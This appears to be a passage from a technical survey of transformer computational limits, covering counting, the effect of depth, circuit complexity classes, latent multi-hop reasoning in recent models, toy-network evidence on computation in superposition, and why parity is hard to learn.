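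The BAPO classes are only a rough guide to what is difficult for transformers. Deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones is BAPO-easy, because one bit is enough to summarise any earlier part, but Schnabel and colleagues cite evidence that transformers have trouble learning a solution that works at new lengths. Conversely, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next appears to be hard in the basic model, although transformers do this routinely. The task becomes easy in a version of the model with several layers of attention.

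Models do much better when they can write out intermediate steps, because each written token needs only a little information from the earlier text. Schnabel and colleagues prove that 2 bits and 3 tokens per step are enough for any problem a computer can solve, although the number of steps may be impractically large. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, did extremely well on the hard tasks, often using thousands of tokens.

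*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proved that this extra reasoning is partly unavoidable. At a fixed bandwidth, the number of reasoning tokens needed to count ones, match triples or find paths must grow at least in proportion to the input. GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly in proportion to the input, Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens, and accuracy dropped substantially when the reasoning budget was too small. Newer models still make mistakes on graphs when they reason briefly. On *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark of questions about real-world graphs in long contexts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 73% of counting questions about reachability at low reasoning effort, and GPT-5.6 Luna 60%.

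### Counting with overlapping vectors

Overlap between directions that is harmless for storage can spoil a computation, such as counting how often a word occurs. If words have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the presence of one typically shifts the reading for another by only 0.016, and a threshold removes the error. But the errors add up in counting. A head can average the vectors of all the tokens in the text, and multiplying the average by the length gives their sum. If one word occurs 1,000 times, its overlap typically changes another word's count by about 16. The feed-forward sublayer receives only the total, so it can't remove these errors one token at a time.

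*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows when this method succeeds. If the width is at least as large as the vocabulary, every token can have a direction perpendicular to all the others, and the counts are exact. If the vocabulary is at least twice the width, the Welch bound implies that for any choice of vectors, some texts of length n cause an error of at least order √n.

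Another way to count tolerates overlap. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so each of the c copies gets a weight of 1/c. A marker on the last position carries this weight to the feed-forward sublayer, which has to turn 1/c back into c. This gets harder as c grows, since 1/99 and 1/100 differ by only 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the number of neurons this takes grows in proportion to the length of the text. The vectors need a width of only order log m for a vocabulary of m tokens, so this method uses less storage but more computation.

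Their paper goes further and argues that in deep networks, a vocabulary larger than the width forces the weights to grow until exact counting is "virtually unlearnable". The theorems behind this are weak at realistic sizes. They rely on the fact that if enough vectors share a space, two of them must be close together. But the bound on that distance is proportional to 1/(m^(1/d) − 1), where m is the vocabulary size and d is the width, and it is trivial unless m exceeds 2ᵈ, which is more than 65,000 tokens even at a width of 16. Counting is also not beyond transformers in general, since Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) show in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that transformers can express any condition built from polynomial inequalities in the token counts.

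Finding how often the most common token occurs is harder, because the network has to keep track of every token at once. For a single layer, Yehudai and colleagues prove that width times heads times bits of precision must be at least of order m or n, whichever is smaller. Their proof turns the task into checking whether two sets share an element. The same check is easy for a BAPO, because what its attention selects can depend on the whole later part of the input. In a single layer, each query depends only on its own token, so a real transformer would need another layer to gather that information first.

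Yehudai and colleagues also trained small transformers to count tokens, with widths of 16 to 64 and vocabularies of 16 to 512. Errors rose with vocabulary size until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Wider models and models with more layers and heads reached that point at larger vocabularies. The paper describes a sharp transition where the vocabulary equals the width, but it reports that accuracy declined steadily, which fits better with interference that builds up gradually.

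Four open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters were also tested on counting without reasoning first. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 became much less accurate as the texts got longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training data contained more code, mathematics or logic, did far better, but their errors grew too. Longer texts should lead to more errors with either counting method, so these results don't show whether the cause was overlapping vectors or the difficulty of turning 1/c back into a count.

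## What does depth add?

A wider layer can compute more features at once, but none of them can build on another feature from the same sublayer, because every neuron reads the vector produced by the previous sublayers. A step that needs the result of another has to happen later in the stack. To get from the Eiffel Tower to Paris, from Paris to France and from France to its head of state in one forward pass, a model needs three lookups in a row. The number of layers is the same for every input, so it limits how long such a chain can be.

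Width can replace depth if the network memorises whole chains of steps. For a task with ten steps and 60 possibilities at each, a network could in principle store a table of answers for all 60¹⁰ combinations, about 6 × 10¹⁷, and look up the right one in a single step. Each further step in the task would make the table 60 times larger. Complexity theorists study whether width can replace depth without such a large table.

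### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists describe highly parallel computation with a class of functions called TC⁰. A function is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can compute it for inputs of any length n, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with n. The gates may include threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort long lists of numbers.

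Transformers of fixed depth stay within TC⁰ if their numbers have limited precision, on the order of log n bits for an input of length n. Attention and feed-forward sublayers consist mostly of sums and products, which threshold circuits can calculate at a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that this holds even if the width grows polynomially with n, provided that a program with very little memory can generate the weights. Transformers also stay within TC⁰ if blank tokens are added to the input.

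Some simple-looking tasks are probably outside TC⁰. One is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person only has to remember the current arrangement, but every update depends on the one before. The general form of this task is recognising a regular language, where a machine with a fixed number of states reads a string one symbol at a time. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph is also probably outside TC⁰.

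A transformer can do both tasks if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. For the cups, it can merge two neighbouring instructions into a single rearrangement without knowing where any cup is. The first round merges the instructions in pairs, and each later round merges the resulting rearrangements in pairs. With n instructions, only one rearrangement is left after log₂ n rounds, so 1,024 instructions take 10 rounds.

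Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can do this for any regular language with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers for about 262,000. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.)

A transformer can find paths in a graph with n points using 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers about 2.1 billion. The construction also needs a token for each pair of points, which records whether a short path connects them, and a blank token for each triple, which checks whether two short paths join into a longer one. This takes about 2 million blank tokens for 128 points and an impractical 10²⁸ or so for 2.1 billion.

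Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers on the cup task, restricted to 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements. They used 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 instructions and recorded how far into a sequence the best model of each size stayed at least 95% accurate. At a width of 512, every five or so extra layers doubled this distance. With six layers, doubling the width increased it by only about seven instructions.

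According to their fitted formulas, a 24-layer model can process about 310 instructions, while a six-layer model would need a width of about 700 trillion to match it. That width is extrapolated from only four tested values, from 128 to 1,024, but even within that range, extra width did little to make up for having fewer layers.

### Following a chain of pointers

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task in which each step depends on where the last one ended. Starting from the current token, the model finds the most recent earlier copy of that token and moves to the token right after it. It repeats this from each new position, for k moves in total.

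In the sequence "b d a b c a", the last token is "a". The earlier "a" is followed by "b", so the answer for k = 1 is "b". The only "b" before that one is followed by "d", so the answer for k = 2 is "d".

The obvious method takes a new layer for every move, but doubling is much faster:

1. In the first layer, every position reads the token just before it.
2. In the second, every position finds the most recent position whose preceding token matches its own token. This is its pointer, and it leads one move ahead.
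3. In the third, every position looks up the position it points to and copies the pointer stored there. Its own pointer now leads two moves ahead.
4. Each further layer doubles the distance again, to four moves, eight moves and so on.

The first layer is necessary because attention has to bring each token to the next position before a later layer can find that position by its preceding token. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) covers this case, where k is 1. For any k, Sanford and colleagues need ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down, so a thousand moves take 11 layers. Each layer has one head, and the width doesn't have to grow with k.

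This takes fewer layers but more total work, because the transformer updates the pointers of all positions in every layer, whereas someone following the chain by hand would visit only k positions. The extra work doesn't add any steps, since attention processes all positions in parallel. When Sanford and colleagues trained transformers on the task, the depth the models needed followed the same logarithmic threshold, and the models had learned a mechanism similar to the one in the proof.

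Researchers compared transformers with Massively Parallel Computation, a model of computing in data centres, to find out whether fewer layers could be enough. In this model, many machines, each with much less memory than the whole input would need, alternate between computing locally and exchanging messages. A transformer can carry out R rounds of this with R + 1 layers, though it may have to be quite wide. The machines can also simulate L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L, with message exchange playing the role of attention. A minimum number of rounds for a task therefore implies a minimum number of layers.

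The minimum comes from an unproved conjecture about distinguishing one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. The conjecture is that machines given only each point's neighbours need on the order of log N rounds to do this.

### Which limits are proved

The results showing that a certain depth is enough are all theorems. Most of the claims that a smaller depth is not enough depend on conjectures about complexity classes:

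- **NC¹** contains the functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute with gates that have two inputs. It includes all of TC⁰.
- **NL** contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory, such as finding paths in directed graphs.
- **NC** allows circuits whose depth is any fixed power of log n, and **P** contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

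| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Transformers with fixed depth, polynomial width and limited precision stay within TC⁰ | Proved |
| Logarithmic depth is enough for regular languages, paths in graphs and pointers | Proved |
| Fixed depth is not enough for every regular language | True if TC⁰ differs from NC¹ |
| Fixed depth is not enough to find paths in directed graphs | True if TC⁰ differs from NL |
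| Following k pointers takes order log k layers if the model is much narrower than the input is long | True if the ring conjecture holds |
| Logarithmic depth is not enough to work out the output of any given logic circuit | True if NC differs from P |

As of August 2026, nobody had proved that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, or even from much larger classes, though most complexity theorists expect that it does. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width might be able to track the cups for any number of instructions, but that width could be far too large for any real model.

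### How trained models use their layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for signs of step-by-step computation in trained models. Most of their experiments ran ten grade-school maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They ran each prompt normally, then again with one layer skipped, and measured how much the outputs of the later layers changed. A large change means later layers were building on the result of the skipped one.

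Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the outputs of later layers a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the model's prediction about as much. The researchers also skipped layers only for the earlier part of a text and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

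They concluded that the first half of the model gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token. Consistent with this, when they applied the output matrix to the vectors of intermediate layers, the predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the model.

The model didn't use later layers for harder problems. The researchers calculated the average depth of the layers with the most influence on later tokens, using 20 questions at each level of difficulty, and it stayed about the same across difficulty levels. They found no increase with the number of steps in a question either.

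Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B an arithmetic problem and, at different depths, replaced the vector of one token at a time with an uninformative average. If the model worked through the calculation in order, the numbers for the last steps would affect the answer until a later layer than the numbers for the first. Instead, all the numbers stopped affecting the answer at about the same depth, near the middle of the model.

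Csordás and colleagues also compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. They trained a linear map from each layer of the smaller model to each layer of the larger one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through both models. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. But a linear map can predict most of a vector and still miss a small component that contains a new result, so the test can't rule out that the larger model also computes something the smaller one doesn't.

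Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) followed this up in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* by studying Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They located the layer at which a model switches from erasing information in the residual stream to strengthening what is already there. The layer's relative position was roughly the same across model sizes, and it didn't shift systematically for harder problems or in models trained to write out long reasoning.

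However, the estimate of how many layers a model really uses depends on the measure. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, which has 64 layers, the switch came at layers 43 to 46. Two other measures, which compare intermediate predictions with the final one, put it at layers 57 to 61. For a small model, one of these two gave layer 20 on one task and layer 1 on another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

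Evidence also suggests that transformers can use their depth better than this. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps, while a fine-tuned Llama model mostly did not. General pretraining may partly explain the difference. Among 132 open base models, deeper ones still tended to perform better, even after the researchers controlled for other aspects of scale.

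If the later layers work independently of one another, all the information they use has to be in the vector at the same time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that width may then be an important bottleneck. A model whose layers build little on one another's results would therefore depend more on storage.

### How many steps models manage without writing

By the formula for pointers, 40 layers, half of an 80-layer model, are enough to follow more than 500 billion moves. In practice, models that must answer immediately manage only a few steps when each step requires recalling a fact.

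Doubling works for pointers because every position can look up its own next step at the same time. Facts stored in feed-forward weights don't have positions in the text, so a layer can look up the second fact only after an earlier layer has found the first. Each step therefore takes more layers, and the model may have to store the same fact in several places. This may be why models are bad at combining some facts they know separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) found that fine-tuned models failed to combine two made-up facts in one pass, but could succeed when one of the two was a real fact from pretraining.

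Tests with real facts can also overestimate this ability. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it gets the answer right without working out the year. They therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

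*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reduced the problem by linking unrelated facts through numbers, as in "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini results are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it with a workaround and mark any answer with visible reasoning as wrong.

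The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that counted from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the models more positions to compute in but no new information. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%, and Opus 4's on two-step questions from 17% to 31%. Extra positions don't add layers, so a lack of depth can't have been the only obstacle.

Greenblatt's other tests help to separate the difficulty of recalling facts from that of chaining them:

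- **Facts supplied in the prompt.** When tables in the prompt listed the possible answers for each step, Claude Opus 4.5 solved two- and three-step problems perfectly and got more than 75% of four-step problems right. This required repeating the problem and the tables. The task was then much closer to following pointers.
- **Facts recalled in parallel.** Asked to add two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%.
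- **One more dependent step.** When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The facts were not quite the same, since this version left out atomic numbers as inputs.

The limit has risen since then. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 puzzles and ran each at least 20 times on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. He estimates that Astra can manage roughly four or five steps, even if some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

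In one set of puzzles, accuracy dropped as the chain of steps got longer. The model had to identify a capital city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani varied how directly the question identified the city.

| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
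| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

This was an informal test with few questions, and Subramani allows that Astra may have skipped some steps. The number of steps also doesn't measure how hard a problem is for people. He cites early indications that Astra, without written reasoning, can solve competition maths problems that take people about 30 minutes, while earlier models could solve ones that take people two or three minutes. Yet Astra fails on chains of facts that he thinks someone who knows the facts could work through in less than two minutes.

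Better pretraining seems to be one cause of the improvement. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how pretraining, architecture and later training affect reasoning without written steps. Models reasoned better this way if their base models had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text more accurately. Some architectural changes also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and describes the correlation with perplexity as strong.

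Perplexity doesn't explain how a model fits more steps into one pass. The model might store facts in more layers, find them in fewer layers or answer more questions through shortcuts. Subramani argues that a specific mechanism must be responsible and suspects the architecture, since Astra reportedly runs some of its layers in a loop.

### Writing down intermediate results

Models can avoid the depth limit by writing out their reasoning. Each token they write joins the input for the next forward pass, which starts again at the first layer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem. If an 80-layer model writes 100 tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps can pass through about 8,000 layers.

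However, little information gets back to the first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, compared with up to 65,536 bits for a vector of width 4,096. Attention can also read the vectors at earlier positions, but a head in layer 10 can use only what those positions had computed by the end of layer 9. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer only through the token the model writes. Csordás and colleagues point out that this restriction has an advantage, because turning a result into a definite token removes noise.

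Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if it writes on the order of log n tokens. The number of possible texts of that length grows only polynomially with n, so a circuit can check every token of every text in parallel and pick the text the transformer would have written. By contrast, on the order of log n extra layers would be enough to track the cups or find paths in a graph.

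Longer reasoning is much more powerful. To solve the cup task, a model can write down the new arrangement after every instruction, so each forward pass makes only one update. For 1,024 instructions, the model writes 1,024 arrangements, while a deeper network uses ten rounds of merging. But writing also works for problems where there is no known way to merge the steps. Sanford and colleagues cite proofs that the written reasoning needed to simulate a computer program grows at most polynomially with the program's running time.

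The measurements by Hu and colleagues fit this account. They tested models that had learned to reason at length. These models were better at complex problems than the models they came from, but didn't use more of their layers for each token. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning over longer sequences.

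## Does training find the computations a network has room for?

A proof that a transformer can carry out a computation usually describes suitable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error, and it may never reach the weights in the proof. Even if a layer learns to compute a new feature, later layers may not use it. A claim that a network "can compute" something may therefore mean that suitable weights exist, that training finds them, or that the network uses the result. The constructions for computing many ANDs with few neurons show only that suitable weights exist.

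### The dispute over compressed computation

Most of the evidence about training comes from toy networks small enough to analyze completely. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues built several such networks to test a method for splitting a network's weights into meaningful parts. One network had 100 input features, each rarely active and with values between −1 and 1. For every feature x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). The residual stream already supplied x, so the feed-forward layer only had to compute the 100 ReLUs, with 50 neurons.

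Without sharing neurons between features, the layer can at best give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all the features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reduced this to about 0.06. It treated all 100 features roughly equally but computed none of them exactly. For an input of 1, the output was about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They avoided the established term "computation in superposition" because they suspected that their network relied less on sparse inputs than that term implies.

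Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation for the low error. The features had random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, so any two of them typically overlapped by about 0.03. Each active feature therefore leaked slightly into the outputs for all the others, and the 50 neurons could reduce the error by cancelling some of this leakage. In effect, the target for feature i was

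ReLU(xᵢ) + the sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ over all features j

where the matrix M contains the corrections for the leakage. The added sum is linear, so cancelling it doesn't require computing any extra ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a simpler network directly on this target, which let them vary M. The advantage over the baseline grew with the size of the entries in M, up to about 0.03, and vanished when M was zero. A network trained with the leakage also lost its advantage when they moved it to the clean task, and further training didn't restore it. As Shi and colleagues point out, these curves come from single runs, and nobody has fully worked out what the network does. But a network that had learned to compute 100 ReLUs should still have beaten the baseline on the clean task.

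The next paper in the dispute was *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the second of whom had also worked on both earlier papers. They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, networks learned only half of the 100 functions when trained with squared error, but all of them when trained with the fourth power of the error.

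A linear network shows why the power matters. Suppose it must pass 100 features through 50 dimensions, and one feature is active with a value of 1. If the network keeps 50 features and drops the others, half the time the error is 0, and half the time it is 1 on a single output. The average is 0.5 whether errors are squared or raised to the fourth power. If all the features share the dimensions evenly, the active feature's output is 0.5 and the other 99 outputs are each off by about 0.05. The squared errors then add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so sharing doesn't reduce the squared error. The fourth powers add up to only about 0.063, because the many small errors now add almost nothing.

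ReLUs change these numbers, but the experiments show a similar preference. To measure how unevenly the error was spread across features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error. It was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with exponents from 2.5 to 8.

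The network trained on fourth powers gives every feature a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. A feature has a weight of about 0.34 to the neurons in its code and about −0.02 to the others. When the feature is active with a positive value, the neurons in its code activate and the ReLU sets the others to zero. The output layer reads the feature from roughly the same neurons. Hänni and colleagues had proposed random codes of this kind in their theoretical work on ANDs.

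To check this description, the researchers built networks from it and compared their fourth-power losses with that of the trained network.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| The trained network's codes, with all weights set by three numbers | 1.13 |
| Best hand-designed codes, with small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Random codes, with no attempt to reduce overlaps | 1.90 |
| 50 features exact, a constant output for the others | about 26 |
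| 50 features exact, the others ignored | about 28 |
| Random weights | about 56 |

The codes therefore account for most of the performance, and the particular codes that training produced don't seem to be special. In another test, the researchers transplanted the activity that one feature produced onto the code neurons of a different feature. The second feature's output was the strongest in every pair they tried. This shows that the output layer uses the codes, which a pattern in the weights alone would not show.

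The outputs are still too small, at about 0.81 of the correct value. Codes overlap, so an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones. Scaling everything down reduces this leakage across dozens of outputs but increases the error on the active feature's output.

This is good evidence that training can produce shared computation, but only on a modest scale of two functions per neuron. A network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, though the researchers didn't check whether it used the same kind of code. The functions are also very simple, since each is a ReLU of a single feature and the network never has to combine two features.

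A fourth-power loss isn't always necessary. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues had already used squared error to train a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. An absolute value takes two ReLUs, one for positive and one for negative inputs, so the network could have handled only 20 features without sharing neurons between them. Its neurons specialised when features were common, and began to serve several features at once as features became rarer. The results may differ from those in the later dispute because this network had another ReLU at the output, which could remove small amounts of interference, and the later networks did not.

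### Networks trained to combine features

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Hänni and colleagues had designed a solution to this all-pairs task in which each neuron reads only a small random subset of the inputs. In the trained networks, every neuron instead reads every input, with one of two weights (roughly 0.1 and −0.25 in a typical case), and contributes to every output.

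We can see how this circuit computes the AND of any two inputs by sorting the neurons into four groups according to their weights for those inputs. The table shows a neuron's output in each group, with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active.

| Active inputs | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
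| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout adds the two outer columns, subtracts the two inner ones and multiplies the result by four. This gives 1 in the row where both inputs are active and 0 in every other row. Other active inputs add noise, but the readout can average much of it away because each group contains many neurons. The same neurons serve all 4,950 pairs, because each pair divides them into different groups.

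In Newgas's approximate error analysis, this dense circuit has lower error than the sparse design when few inputs are active. Training produced the dense circuit even when there were enough neurons to give every AND its own. But the experiment made the task easier in other ways. The readout layer had about 10 million weights, far more than the theoretical minimum, and the loss counted the rare cases in which one or both inputs of a pair were active more heavily.

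The circuit also needs sparse inputs. When about 10 or more inputs were active, networks with no more neurons than inputs tended to learn poorer solutions. Some added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4, which doesn't compute AND. Others left the first layer's weights at their random starting values and relied entirely on the readout.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) asked whether training would find anything like the output channels in Adler and Shavit's construction, where both inputs of an AND connect to the same set of neurons. They trained a network with 16 neurons to decide whether at least one of eight ANDs was true, and it learned such channels. For one AND, for example, both inputs had positive weights to the same six neurons. The network also had neurons that counted as evidence against an AND, and many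 of these responded when only one of that AND's two inputs was active.

The channels overlapped, although there were enough neurons for each AND to have two of its own. Adler and colleagues suggest this happened because overlapping arrangements far outnumber separate ones, so gradient descent is more likely to find an overlapping one. If so, shared neurons don't always mean that a network is short of neurons.

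The researchers then tested the limit with ANDs of four inputs, using 32 inputs in total and layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In all three cases, errors began to accumulate when the number of ANDs roughly equaled the number of neurons. They explain this by counting weights. A layer with 32 neurons and 32 inputs has 1,024 weights, and about a quarter of them are positive weights to neurons that count as evidence for an AND. An AND of four inputs uses four of these weights for each neuron in its channel, so 256 weights are enough for 64 places across all the channels. With 32 ANDs, each channel gets two neurons, and the network started to fail when channels had fewer than about two.

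By the same calculation, a layer with 64 inputs could handle twice as many ANDs, so one AND per neuron isn't a general limit. But it is still far below what the theoretical constructions allow for large networks, and Adler and colleagues say that their networks don't really achieve superposition. They also found no sign that the networks switched to a different method once the channels no longer fitted.

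### Why a successful probe proves little

Researchers usually can't read a circuit off a language model's weights like this, so they often train a probe to test whether the activations after a layer contain a feature such as "is a recipe in French". A successful probe doesn't establish that the layer has learned to compute the feature.

Hänni and colleagues proved that even a layer with random weights makes ANDs of features readable, so a probe may find an AND that training never had any use for. This happens in some of the networks that Newgas trained with many active inputs.

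Running the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights in that layer would show how much of the probe's success comes from training, but not whether later layers use the feature. To test that, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes accordingly, as in the transplant test. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a scale from "present in the activations" to "explains the computation", and place successful probes near the bottom.

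Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. The same survey cites an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had hardly moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A probe or dictionary may therefore read many more features from a layer than the model has learned to compute and use.

### Parity: possible but hard to learn

Parity is the standard example of a function that transformers can compute but have trouble learning. The task is to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, as 1011 does.

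To do this in a single pass, an attention head can average over the string, which gives the share of ones, here 3/4. The feed-forward sublayer then has to turn this share into the answer, which switches between no and yes each time the number of ones increases by 1. For 1,000 bits, a share of 0.500 means no and 0.501 means yes, so the sublayer has to approximate a function that switches a thousand times.

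Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty through average sensitivity. This is the number of bits in a typical input that would change the answer if flipped. For a string of n bits, the average sensitivity is

- n for parity, because flipping any bit changes the answer
- about √n for a majority vote, because a single bit matters only when the vote is close
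- 1 for the task of reporting the first bit

They prove that a transformer can compute a very sensitive function of a long input only if it has large weights or greatly magnifies small differences. The magnification can come from layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed size. For parity, the weights or the magnification must keep growing as the input gets longer.

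Hahn and Rofin show that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity, even a tiny random change to its weights ruins the answers on long enough inputs. With the answers written as +1 and −1, the outputs change by about 1 in mean square, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. The weights that solve parity are therefore isolated points surrounded by weights that do badly. Gradient descent chooses its direction from how the error changes nearby, so it has little to guide it to these points. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues similarly that the rapidly oscillating function in the feed-forward sublayer causes the error to curve steeply around the solution.

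Hahn and Rofin measured how much small changes to the weights affected transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the effect grew steadily with string length. For majority votes, first bits and averages, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. When networks learned the parity of 25 bits, their error dropped suddenly and their sensitivity to weight changes rose sharply at the same time.

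So training can find parity for short strings. The theorem is about the limit of very long inputs, and it describes the region around a solution, not the path training takes. It also applies to transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that it is an open question whether the same limits apply to language models, where tokens attend only to what precedes them.

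### When partial progress gives no signal

The task gets harder if only some of the bits count and the network has to learn which. Suppose the answer is the parity of 10 bits out of 20. There are 184,756 ways to choose the 10 bits, and the parity of any wrong choice matches the answer on exactly half of all inputs. Even a choice with nine of the ten bits right is therefore no better than guessing, so the network's error doesn't fall as it gets closer to the right choice.

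The data contain enough information, so the difficulty lies in the learning method. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, can find the right 10 bits from a few dozen examples. But *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states that without some intermediate supervision, no method that learns from approximate gradients can beat guessing with a polynomial number of examples and steps if the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to the input length.

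In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) generalise this idea. They define a task's globality as the smallest number of input tokens that must be combined to predict the answer better than chance, given how often each token occurs. They conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently begin to learn a task from scratch only if the task's globality stays constant as the input grows.

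In Abbe and colleagues' main example, a model must tell one ring of 2n points from two rings of n points. It is given a shuffled list of connections and two points that may or may not be in the same ring. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps for n of 7 or more. The number of steps needed rose roughly exponentially with n, including in larger models. They also proved that gradient descent fails on a variant with three rings, under certain technical assumptions.

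However, globality doesn't explain why the parity of all the bits is hard to learn, because its definition assumes that the model knows the number of ones, which determines the parity. Most other hardness theorems don't cover this case either. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that they usually show only that some function in a class is hard to learn, not that a particular one is. It cites more recent proofs that the parity of all the bits is itself hard to learn by gradient descent.

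### Intermediate steps and easier examples

Parity becomes much easier if the network writes down a running answer after each bit. For 1011, the running answers are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each one depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays constant however long the string is. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers this way, small changes to the weights had little effect even at lengths of around 300.

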